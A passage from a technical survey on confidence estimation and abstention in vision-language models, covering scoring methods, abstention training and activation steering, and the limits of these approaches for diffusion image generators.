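$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90\text{ nats}$$

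where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the language model judges "red" and "crimson" to mean the same thing here, the groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. The system abstains when the entropy is above a threshold.

One way to estimate *p(c)* is to count the answers in each group. Another is to add up the model's probabilities for those answers and rescale the sums to total 1. In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) call the version based on probabilities "semantic entropy" and the one based on counts "cluster entropy".

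They compared several scores on four open vision-language models. A-OKVQA contains picture questions that require common sense or general knowledge, and VizWiz is the set of blind people's questions from the previous section. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the four models.

| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.73 | 0.74 |
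| Self-evaluation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Grouping by meaning clearly helped. But semantic entropy only matched the average token probability on A-OKVQA and did worse on VizWiz, even though it needs several answers instead of one. Results also varied between models. On A-OKVQA, semantic entropy was the better score for both LLaVA models but reached only 0.59 for Qwen-VL.

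Sampling also costs more and gives few distinct scores. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's tests, sampling five answers per question cost $9.83 per 100 questions, compared with $1.85 for one answer. With five samples, the share that agree with the most common answer can take at most five values. If more than 1% of the unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold on that share can meet a 1% error limit. This may explain why agreement gave no coverage at the 1% limit on HR-Bench-8k, a set of questions about very large images. Its average coverage there over seven limits from 1% to 30% was 56%.

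### Changing the picture and the question

VL-Uncertainty changes the input for each answer. It blurs the picture by increasing amounts and has a language model reword the question with increasing freedom. It then pairs the blurred pictures with the reworded questions in order, from mildest to strongest. The vision-language model answers each pair, and the method groups the answers and computes their entropy as before.

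The changes have to preserve the meaning. If "What is the man holding?" became "What is the man wearing?", even a model that was sure of both answers would appear uncertain. Zhang and colleagues chose blur because it leaves every object in its place. They compare it to a short-sighted person taking off their glasses. If the person still recognizes an object, they are probably sure of it. They report that the method beat earlier detectors on ten models and four benchmarks. They measured the share of answers that a single threshold sorts correctly into hallucinated and not hallucinated. That share depends on the threshold and on how many answers are wrong, so it is a weaker measure of how well the method ranks answers than AUROC.

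Blurring a picture can change its meaning. Even a little blur can make the date on a milk carton unreadable, and the model's answers may then vary even if it read the original correctly. The opposite failure is harder to notice. If a model answers without using the picture, its answer will stay the same however blurred the picture is, and the method will count this as certainty.

In *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering*, Ren and Chandra (2026) also found that changing a single model's input revealed little about whether its answers were right. They showed three models each video in four ways, including with more frames and in reverse order. On HERBench, a set of questions about long videos, ranking answers by how stable they were across the four versions gave a 15% higher (worse) AURC than ranking them by the model's own probability. Comparing answers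 from different models worked much better. A score trained on one model's four responses lowered the AURC by less than 2% on two test sets, while a score trained on one response from each of the three models lowered it by 14% and 18%.

When the first answer has low confidence, ReCoVERR asks follow-up questions about the picture to gather more evidence. For example, such a system might ask whether a man is wearing a uniform before accepting that he is at work. Mushtaq and colleagues object that methods based on sub-questions add several computationally heavy steps and often assume that the model's confidence is already well calibrated.

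### Confidence from the question alone

Unlike a text-only question, a question about a picture may suggest an answer that the picture contradicts. A model asked the colour of a banana can reply "yellow" without using the photograph. The token probability may then be high and the sampled answers may all agree, even if the banana in the photograph is green. Mushtaq and colleagues show LLaVA-7B giving confident wrong answers to VizWiz questions that cannot be answered from the photographs.

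The black-image comparison that Xu, Wu and colleagues used to score claims can also test for this. If confidence in an answer hardly falls when a blank or unrelated picture replaces the original, the answer probably came mostly from the question. High confidence without the picture can still be well calibrated. For example, if 85% of the bananas in a test are yellow, a model that cannot see them is right to give "yellow" a confidence of 0.85. But it is a mistake to keep that confidence when the photograph shows a green banana.

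Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the whole picture in their medical study, whereas Ortiz removed only part of the evidence. He asked the same 300 questions with up to 18 frames from each video, and then with six frames taken from either the whole video or one half of it. He measured token probability and stated confidence with separate prompts, so each measure has its own accuracy figure.

| Frames shown | Accuracy, letter-only prompt | Mean token probability | Accuracy, confidence prompt | Mean stated confidence |
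|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 | 76.4% | 0.818 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 72.6% | 0.786 |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 0.861 | 74.3% | 0.792 |
| 6, second half | 78.7% | 0.872 | 74.7% | 0.800 |

A model's confidence should match its chance of being right, not the number of frames it is given. By that standard, stated confidence did fairly well in Ortiz's study. With six frames from the whole video, it fell by 3.2 points and accuracy fell by 3.8. Token probability did worse, falling by only 1.0 point when the model was given the first half of each video, while accuracy fell by 5.1. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence, because its confidence hardly changed after it lost two-thirds of the frames, but its accuracy hardly changed either. The study used one model and 300 questions, so differences of a few points could be due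 to chance.

A threshold of 0.71 on stated confidence also kept the error rate steady, at 9.4% with all the frames and 9.3% with six, because coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. But the error rate moved in opposite directions for different types of question. For questions that ask only for a description, coverage stayed at 81% while the error rate rose from 7% to 14%. For questions about the order of events, coverage fell from 53% to 40% and the error rate fell from 17% to 7.5%.

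Ren and Chandra give clearer evidence that models can be confident without visual support. They wrote 178 two-option questions about videos that reverse an expected event, so that common sense favors the wrong option. Three models from different families answered 16% to 38% of these correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their mean confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, and doubling the number of frames changed their accuracy by about one point at most. All three gave the same answer to 65% of the questions, and 85% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 31% on ordinary questions with clearly visible evidence. Comparing different models therefore does not protect against errors caused by an expectation they share.

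### Learned scores

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) framed visual question answering as selective prediction. The best models tested answered over 70% of the questions in VQA v2 correctly. With softmax probability as the confidence score, however, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions if at most 1% of the answers given could be wrong. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have let them answer more than 70%. A better confidence score could therefore let the models answer many more questions at the same error rate, without making them more accurate.

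Whitehead and colleagues also trained a small network, called a selector, to predict from the model's internal representations whether an answer was right. Later selectors differ mainly in their inputs.

#### Reading hidden activations

HARMONY uses VisualBERT, a network designed to process text together with image features, to estimate the probability that a vision-language model's answer is right. VisualBERT's inputs are the text of the question and answer, the probability of each answer token, and the vision-language model's hidden activations, which are the vectors computed inside its layers. HARMONY takes these activations at the question and answer tokens, because by then the vision-language model has combined information from the picture with the text.

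Mushtaq and colleagues compared HARMONY with two simpler learned scores. MSF applies a small network to the hidden activations, and LARS learns from the token probabilities. On A-OKVQA, the average AUROC over four models was 0.78 for MSF, 0.79 for LARS and 0.83 for HARMONY. On VizWiz, the averages were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.88, in the same order. All three beat every untrained score in the earlier table, by a wider margin on VizWiz, where many photographs do not show the answer. The next table gives coverage at a fixed risk for LLaVA-13B.

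| Score | A-OKVQA, 10% risk | A-OKVQA, 20% risk | VizWiz, 10% risk | VizWiz, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSF | 50.6% | 89.5% | 11.9% | 37.8% |
| LARS | 61.8% | 90.5% | 8.9% | 29.1% |
| HARMONY | 64.8% | 92.2% | 20.2% | 41.1% |

Mushtaq and colleagues retrained the LLaVA-13B selector on A-OKVQA with some inputs left out to see which ones mattered. The text alone gave an AUROC of 0.59. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.80, adding activations instead raised it to 0.81, and adding both raised it to 0.84. Probabilities and activations therefore contain much of the same information, but each also contains some that the other lacks. For LLaVA-7B, the best activations came from the middle of the network rather than the last layer, perhaps because the last layers mostly serve to choose the next token.

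HARMONY needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most proprietary models. It also needs labelled answers. In a test with LLaVA-13B, it needed about 2,000 of them to match the average token probability and about 6,000 to beat the earlier learned scores. When Mushtaq and colleagues mixed in questions from OK-VQA, a dataset HARMONY had not been trained on, its AUROC fell, as did those of the other scores, but remained higher than theirs. This is a mild test, since OK-VQA and the original dataset both contain questions about pictures that require general knowledge.

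#### Scoring visual evidence

SIEVES needs only what the model outputs. It requires the answering model to zoom in on parts of the picture and show the crops it used. A smaller model, based on Gemma-3-4B, then reads the picture, the question, the crops, the reasoning and the answer, and estimates three things:

- *Correctness* is whether the answer is right.
- *Localization* is whether the crops contain the relevant part of the picture. In training, the label is 1 if, on average, the crops include at least 75% of each region marked as relevant.
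- *Coherence* is whether the answer fits the crops. Another vision-language model supplied the labels, which matched human judgements on 92% of a sample of 200.

The final score is a weighted average of the three, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer that sounds confident may therefore get a lower score if the crop shows the wrong can on a shelf.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector on answers from one open model, Pixel-Reasoner. They applied it to five benchmarks not used in training, and to o3 and Gemini-3-Pro without further training. The table compares SIEVES with a selector of the same size that received the same crops but was trained only to predict correctness.

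| Benchmark | Risk limit | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini-3-Pro, correctness only | Gemini-3-Pro, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details) | 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large images) | 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (charts, aerial images and others) | 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz | 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
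| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

SIEVES had higher coverage in all ten comparisons, so its training carried over to stronger models and new questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that a selector trained on text learns how one model expresses doubt, which varies between models, whereas a selector can compare a crop directly with the picture.

The table makes the improvement look larger than it is over the full range of limits, because it shows only the strictest limit for each benchmark at which at least one method had a coverage of 10% or more. Averaged over seven limits from 1% to 30%, coverage rose from 61.0% to 70.8% for o3 on V* Bench and from 80.1% to 80.8% for Gemini-3-Pro on HR-Bench-8k. The 95% for Gemini-3-Pro on V* Bench was also relatively easy to reach, because the model was already right 94.3% of the time and a 5% limit required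 removing very few errors. An untrained model that judged each answer "yes" or "no" reached 93.5%.

A further test fixed the threshold in advance, using held-out questions like those in training. Each right answer by o3 earned 1 point, each wrong answer lost 2, and each abstention scored 0, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions over the five benchmarks, against 6.6 for the correctness-only selector. But the threshold was far too strict for HR-Bench-8k, which was easy for o3. SIEVES earned 18 points there, while answering every question would have earned about 46, given o3's accuracy. On VizWiz, which was hard for o3, the threshold prevented heavy losses: SIEVES gained 6 points, while answering every question would have lost about 59.

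SIEVES can also improve confidence estimates based on agreement among samples. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach weighted each of five answers by its SIEVES score, coverage on HR-Bench-8k at 1% risk rose from 0% to 17.8%, while total cost rose by only 0.3%.

### When the data change

Coverage can fall quickly on new data, such as questions about videos with sound. *Knowing When to Answer* (Tran, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about musical performances, such as how many instruments are playing. The most accurate model, QA-TIGER, answered about 77% of the questions correctly. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, it could answer 14.3% of questions at 1% risk and 41.5% at 5% risk. A score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 78% and 81%.

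Their own score, ACR, keeps the softmax probability *C*_M and corrects it where it seems unreliable. One small network estimates the chance *C*_R that the answer is right from the model's combined audio, video and text features, together with its logits. Another chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for each question:

$$C(x)=\alpha(x)\,C_M(x)+(1-\alpha(x))\,C_R(x)$$

The table shows QA-TIGER's coverage on familiar questions and on a harder collection made to test generalization, which separates common from rare cases.

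| Questions | Softmax, 1% risk | ACR, 1% risk | Softmax, 5% risk | ACR, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.3% | 17.2% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Harder collection, common cases | 6.0% | 6.1% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| Harder collection, rare cases | 0.2% | 6.5% | 13.5% | 14.6% |

On the harder collection, accuracy was still about 68%, but the softmax score's coverage at 5% risk fell by more than half. ACR helped in every row, though mostly by a few points, and its results remained far below those of a perfect ranking. Tran and colleagues chose the best threshold for each set of test questions, so a certified threshold would give lower coverage.

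Ren and Chandra found that a learned score can also make the ranking worse on new data. For each of three models, they trained a score on four of their five development datasets and tested it on the fifth, holding out each dataset in turn. The AURC fell by 12% on average but rose by 16% in the worst case. They then tried to predict from unlabelled data when the learned score would be safe to use. This seemed to work at first, but on a new set of 3,200 questions it barely improved the ranking on average and made one model's ranking slightly worse.

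To solve this, they labelled half of the new videos, trained another score on them, and used a learned score only if it clearly improved the ranking of those labelled answers. Otherwise, the system kept the model's own probability. On the other half of the videos, this lowered the AURC by 17% on HERBench and 19% on Perception Test, a set of questions about short videos. When the system answered half the questions, its error rate fell from 37% to 31% on HERBench and from 15% to 8% on Perception Test.

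The method needed about 1,000 labelled questions for each new dataset and twelve model calls per question. Smaller labelled samples were less reliable. In one trial with only 20% of the videos labelled, a score passed the check even though it raised the AURC by 16%. Labels also could not make up for a lack of useful information, since a score trained on the same labels but using only the model's own confidence changed the AURC by less than 0.3% on either test set.

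## Training and steering vision-language models to abstain

A threshold on a confidence score leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also try to make the model itself decline to answer by changing its instructions, its training, or its internal activations while it runs. These approaches work best if the model already has some information about whether a question can be answered.

### What the activations contain

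*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) looked for that information using 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenarios. In each pair, the first video shows the answer, and the second scenario differs in one respect that makes the answer unknowable.

| Change | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A wall hides the outcome | 202 |
| The video stops before the outcome | 500 |
| The question asks for a detail that the video does not show | 202 |
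| The question has a false premise, such as a ball of a colour not in the scene | 500 |

Their score multiplies accuracy on the answerable items by the difference between two abstention rates:

$$\text{PECS}=\text{accuracy}\times\max(0,\;\text{abstention}_{\text{unknowable}}-\text{abstention}_{\text{answerable}})$$

A model scores 0 if it always abstains or never abstains. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.29. It abstained on 49% of the unknowable items, while GPT-5 Mini abstained on only 3%. False premises were easier to detect than missing visual evidence. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 58% of the false-premise questions but on only about a tenth of the videos that stopped early.

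The prompt may have encouraged guessing by telling the model that it was part of a robot, that accuracy and efficiency were critical, and that it should give a final answer. If a video stops just before a seesaw tips, a model could reasonably take "Which side tips?" as a request for a prediction. But the models often did more than guess. In samples of unsupported answers from six models, 87% to 99% described events not in the video.

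Pramono and colleagues recorded Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at each of 37 layers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to separate unknowable items from answerable ones. They trained each probe on one row of the table and tested it on another. A probe trained on videos with and without a wall reached an AUROC of 0.91 on false-premise questions, where the video had not changed, so it had learned more than how to detect a wall.

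Other pairings worked less well. The average over all 12 was 0.79 and the lowest was 0.57. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer for each pairing. The probes did about as well when the unknowable items were limited to those the model had answered anyway. Two other open models gave similar results.

Pramono and colleagues conclude that the models detect missing evidence but fail to express it. That conclusion may be too strong, since the probe was trained on labelled examples to find signs of missing evidence, and the model may not use the same information when it answers. HARMONY, the learned score in the previous section, also uses hidden activations, but only to assess an answer after the model has produced it.

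### Giving permission to abstain

The easiest intervention is to add an instruction to the prompt. Pramono and colleagues added one sentence telling the model not to guess if the evidence was insufficient and to respond "I don't know". The table shows how often four of the models abstained.

| Model | Unknowable, no instruction | Unknowable, instruction | Answerable, no instruction | Answerable, instruction |
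|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 57% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

All 16 models abstained more often on answerable items, though usually by only a few points. Accuracy on those items hardly changed, even for Gemma. This may be partly because the judges were told to credit a correct answer in the reasoning even if the model then declined to answer.

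False refusals rise because the instruction applies to every question. Suppose a model chooses between several answers and "unanswerable" by taking the option with the highest logit, and the instruction adds a fixed amount *b* to the logit for "unanswerable". The model then switches to abstaining whenever

$$z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{unanswerable}}<b$$

With *b* = 2, the model switches to abstaining on an unanswerable question where the answer led by 1, but also on an answerable question where it led by 1.5. The more answerable questions have a small lead, the more of them the model wrongly abstains on. A good instruction can do more than shift the model towards abstaining, for example by making it check the evidence first, but such a shift would explain why the same wording affects models so differently.

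In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) gave two models a prompt that told them not to guess. On UNK-VQA, the prompt raised LLaVA-1.6's abstention on unanswerable questions from 33% to 94%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. For Qwen3.5-2B, the same prompt raised abstention only from 12.6% to 16.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. In *CLIP-UP*, Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025) found a similar contrast between models on open-ended questions. An instruction to reply "I cannot answer" when information was insufficient raised InternVL3-8B's abstention recall from 15% to 55% and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by less than 3 points. For Ovis2-16B, recall rose from 12% to 94% and accuracy fell from 70% to 29%.

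An instruction can also make a model refuse more often without directing it to the evidence. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 900 questions from MoHoBench. InternVL3-2B refused 14% of the questions without an instruction and 41% when told to refuse if the picture gave too little evidence. It refused 55% when told only to refuse requests that "should not be answered". When told to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest normally, it refused 27%, although none of the questions was harmful.

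Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered the refusal rate by about 8 points for both InternVL3 models but raised it by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All 900 questions were unanswerable, so these results do not show how many answerable questions the instructions would have made the models refuse.

### Training on answerable and unanswerable questions

If every training example were a refusal, a model could score perfectly in training by refusing everything. Developers therefore mix in answerable questions, ideally as close as possible to the unanswerable ones. Vardi and colleagues built 699 such training pairs, each containing an answerable and an unanswerable version of a multiple-choice question. They made the unanswerable version by removing the correct option, replacing the options with those of another question, or replacing the picture. Each training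 batch contained both versions.

The training target *y* is the correct option for an answerable question and "I cannot answer" for an unanswerable one. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},q,I)$$

where *I* is the picture, *q* the question and *y_t* the *t*-th token of the target. This rewards correct answers and correct refusals alike. But it also makes the result depend on the mix of examples. If two kinds of question look the same to the model and half of them are unanswerable in training, the loss is lowest when the model gives refusal a probability of one half. If only 5% are unanswerable in use, the model will refuse too often.

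CLIP-UP gives a vision-language model an extra input without changing the model's weights. It joins the question to each answer option, encodes each result with a variant of CLIP, and multiplies each text vector by the picture's vector, entry by entry. The entries of each product add up to the usual CLIP similarity but carry more detail than the sum. A trained linear layer converts the products for all the options into one vector, which the model receives alongside the picture and the text. If no option matches the picture, that vector can indicate that the question has no answer. A fuller version also trains LoRA layers, which are small additions to the model's existing weights.

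The table shows results on MM-UPD, averaged over its three kinds of unanswerable question. An item counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every ordering of the options. In the last column, the model must get both versions of a question right.

| Model | Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 67.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Instruction to abstain | 65.9% | 43.6% | 31.4% |
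| | Ordinary LoRA training | 62.6% | 76.7% | 50.3% |
| | CLIP-UP with LoRA | 60.7% | 83.3% | 53.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | None | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Instruction to abstain | 86.4% | 80.2% | 70.4% |
| | Ordinary LoRA training | 86.3% | 82.1% | 71.6% |
| | CLIP-UP with LoRA | 85.8% | 90.9% | 79.2% |

The first row for each model is an unfavorable baseline, because the prompt required the model to reply with the letter of an option. Without that requirement, InternVL3-8B abstained correctly on 44% of the unanswerable questions. Training helped LLaVA far more than the instruction did. For InternVL3-8B, ordinary training was barely better than the instruction, but CLIP-UP gained almost 9 points in the last column.

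CLIP-UP keeps much of its effect without CLIP. When Vardi and colleagues fed the linear layer a constant instead of the CLIP products, LLaVA still got both versions right 45% of the time, versus 51% with CLIP and 38% with the best prompt. Training on pairs evidently led the model to use more of the information it had already extracted from the picture. Open-ended questions were harder. CLIP-UP without LoRA raised LLaVA's recall on them from 11% to 77% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 68% to 40%.

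#### Training on preferences

Preference training uses two responses to the same question, a preferred one *y⁺* and a rejected one *y⁻*. For an unanswerable question, the preferred response would be a refusal and the rejected one an invented answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

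where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. It rewards the model for raising the probability of *y⁺* relative to *y⁻*, compared with the original model. ORPO and SimPO are variants that need no reference model.

Suresh and colleagues compared these methods with supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the desired responses. They used 10,000 training examples and tested on the same 900 unanswerable questions. The table gives refusal rates without an added instruction.

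| Model | Original | Supervised | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

After supervised training, 28% of InternVL3-2B's responses both refused and attempted an answer, up from 2%. Such a response might say "the picture does not show this, but it is probably a school", which still gives the user a guess.

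The side effects on answerable tasks looked small. No trained model refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image, and accuracy on MMMU changed by −2.2 to +0.9 points. But any photograph allows some description, so the first test is too easy to show whether a model refuses borderline questions. A harder test would ask about small but legible details in the same pictures.

### Steering the activations

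Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. The simplest version averages the activations *h* from questions that the model refused, subtracts the average from questions that it answered, and adds the resulting vector *v* to the activations for a new question:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The strength α scales the steering vector. Suresh and colleagues found that steering raised refusals on MoHoBench by 4 to 8 points without an instruction. A random vector of the same length produced no clear increase. The steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe pictures, and their MMMU accuracy changed by less than half a point.

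Pramono and colleagues used a similar vector, the difference between activations on unknowable and answerable items, to test whether this signal affects behaviour. When the prompt allowed abstention, adding the vector made Qwen3-VL-8B abstain on 54% of answerable items, up from 11%. Subtracting it cut abstention on unknowable items from 67% to 32%. When the prompt didn't allow abstention, adding the vector had almost no effect. Both interventions made the model's abstention decisions worse, so they show that the vector influences abstention but not that steering improves it.

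#### Finding a feature with a sparse autoencoder

A difference of averages can mix many properties of the questions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from a large set. Hasanov and colleagues used existing autoencoders for LLaVA-1.6 to build Dr. No, as follows:

1. The encoder turns the 4,096 activations at one layer into 32,768 feature values *a_j*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder has a direction *d_j* for each feature and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

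$$\hat h=\sum_j a_j d_j+b$$

2. The researchers took 5,000 answerable multiple-choice questions about pictures and made 20,000 unanswerable ones by swapping the picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the correct option. They kept only those that LLaVA handled correctly.
3. For each feature, they compared its average value on the questions LLaVA declined with its average on those it answered. The best feature at layer 24 averaged 19.9 on the first group and 4.5 on the second.
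4. They selected the three features most associated with abstaining and the three most associated with answering, and added up the directions in each group to get *v_A* and *v_C*.
5. While LLaVA reads a new question, Dr. No changes the activations at the chosen layer to

$$h'=h+g\,\alpha\,(v_A-v_C)$$

The gate *g* is meant to protect answerable questions. It depends on *u*, the average value of the abstention features on the new question:

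$$g=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right)$$

Here τ is halfway between the typical values of *u* for declined and answered questions, and *T* is a quarter of the gap between them. A typical declined question therefore gets σ(2), or 88% of the full push, and a typical answered one gets σ(−2), or 12%.

The table compares Dr. No with the abstention prompt on LLaVA-1.6. Each cell gives accuracy on answerable questions, then on unanswerable ones.

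| Test | Neither | Abstention prompt | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% / 33.2% | 6.1% / 93.8% | 31.5% / 50.3% |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 81.1% / 32.3% | 75.7% / 56.1% | 80.4% / 40.9% |
| MM-UPD, options do not fit the question | 78.8% / 65.3% | 73.8% / 87.2% | 77.9% / 77.4% |
| MM-UPD, question does not fit the picture | 76.3% / 78.1% | 63.0% / 97.1% | 75.1% / 84.6% |

Dr. No loses fewer correct answers than the prompt does, but it also detects fewer unanswerable questions. Hasanov and colleagues write that it beats the prompt on all three parts of MM-UPD, but on their main measure, success on both versions of a question, it does so only when the question does not fit the picture (57.6% against 52.3%). The prompt does better when the correct option is missing (37.7% against 30.2%) and when the options do not fit (50.5% against 45.5%). Using both together gave the best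 average, 49.2%.

Simpler methods come close to Dr. No's results. On UNK-VQA, the researchers combined the two accuracies into a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Dr. No scored 38.7 and the unsteered model 35.2. Adding a constant of 2 to the logit for "Unanswerable" scored 38.0, although that constant was chosen in hindsight as the best of eight. On MM-UPD, withholding answers with a low token probability got both versions right 48.1% of the time on average, compared with 44.4% for Dr. No without the prompt. Steering with random features gave almost no improvement on either test, so the choice of features matters.

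### Whether the stated reason is right

A model can refuse an unanswerable question for a bad reason. Suresh and colleagues used a language model to sort refusals by the reason given. Without an instruction, 62% of InternVL3-2B's refusals cited a problem with the evidence or the question, and the rest gave no clear reason. The share citing such a problem rose to 77% with the evidence instruction and to 100% after supervised training.

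These labels describe what a model states in its refusal, and training can teach it the wording without teaching it to check the picture. A refusal that cites the evidence can also be unhelpful, for example on MoHoBench's subjective and philosophical questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 68% of these questions when the evidence instruction came after the question, up from 6% with no instruction.

The other studies did not check reasons. CLIP-UP trains models to abstain with one fixed sentence, answers in Dr. No's tests are letters, and the judges for TRAPSBench accepted any refusal, even a reply of "neither" to a question with two options. TRAPSBench would suit a stricter test because its designers know exactly what they hid or changed in each pair. A judge could require the refusal to mention the wall, for example. He and colleagues' reading of explanations on TUBench suggests that scores would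 then fall considerably.

### New kinds of unanswerable question

Most of the reported gains are on defects similar to those used to build the method. CLIP-UP's training pairs cover the same three defects as MM-UPD, though with different pictures. Its signal measures how well a question matches the whole picture, so it may not help when someone asks for the date on a milk carton and the date is blurred, because the question still matches the picture well.

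Dr. No did worst on questions where the correct option was missing, even though its search for features included 5,000 of them. This may be because LLaVA seldom declined such questions, so few passed the filter in step 2. Dr. No's settings also did not carry over between tests. Hasanov and colleagues used labelled examples from UNK-VQA and MM-UPD to choose a different layer and strength for each. In a text-only test on Qwen3.5-2B, features found on altered mathematics problems helped with other mathematics questions but slightly worsened the balance on questions that require combining several facts.

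Pramono and colleagues tested transfer most directly, by taking a steering vector from one kind of scenario and applying it to another. Vectors from scenarios with hidden outcomes or unobservable details raised abstention on answerable items of other kinds from 11% to 75%. Vectors from scenarios with early endings or false premises raised it only to 15%, although the early-ending vector produced 70% abstention on its own kind of video. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall hiding the outcome makes the missing evidence obvious, whereas a video that stops early still looks complete.

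## Why language-model methods do not transfer directly to image generation

Confidence methods for text assume that sampled answers agree when the model's confidence is high, that the model provides the probability of its answer, that a second model can determine whether two answers mean the same thing, and that each answer is either right or wrong. All four assumptions are doubtful when the output is an image.

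### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a network called the denoiser predicts that noise from the noisy picture *x_t*, the noise level *t* and the caption *y*. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise it predicts. In a common version called DDPM, each step is

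$$x_{t-1}=a_t x_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)+\eta_t$$

where *ε_θ* is the denoiser's prediction, θ stands for its weights, *a_t* and *b_t* are fixed constants, and *η_t* is a little fresh noise. The prompt takes the place of the caption and influences every step. Some versions add no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole picture. Many models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

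### Variety and doubt

Semantic entropy treats a wide spread of meanings among sampled answers as a sign of doubt. This makes sense for a question with one answer, but a prompt usually leaves much of the picture open. Suppose a generator draws four pictures for each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Pictures | Entropy | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an animal" | a dog, a cat, a horse, a bird | 1.39 nats | 4 of 4 |
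| "seven candles" | six candles each time | 0 | 0 of 4 |

A system that abstained at high entropy would withhold four good pictures that differ from one another and release four bad ones that share the same mistake. Most factual questions have far fewer right answers than an image prompt has acceptable pictures, although text models can also repeat a mistake and some text prompts, such as "Name an animal", have many right answers.

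*Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) tested disagreement between samples on four generators. The uncertainty score was the difference between two pictures generated from the same prompt, computed either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. The table shows the average AUROC for using this score to separate unusual prompts from detailed descriptions of ordinary photographs.

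| Unusual prompts | Pixel difference | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of microscope images | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Descriptions of satellite and aerial images | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Descriptions of textures | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Vague prompts that only name an object | 0.59 | 0.51 |

A value of 0.5 is chance, so the score was nearly useless or worse. Values well below 0.5 mean that two pictures for an unfamiliar subject tended to be more alike than two for a familiar one. This may be because microscope and aerial images have less varied layouts, but the study did not test that explanation. The study also measured whether the score identified unusual prompts, not whether the pictures were wrong.

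### The probability of a picture

A language model computes the probability of each token as it writes, so finding the probability of the whole answer takes almost no extra computation. A diffusion model can make a picture without computing the picture's probability. For DDPM, the exact probability is intractable, so researchers use a lower bound. According to *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025), computing that bound for one picture takes hundreds to thousands of runs of the network. Diffusion models that add no fresh noise during sampling allow an exact calculation, but it also takes many runs.

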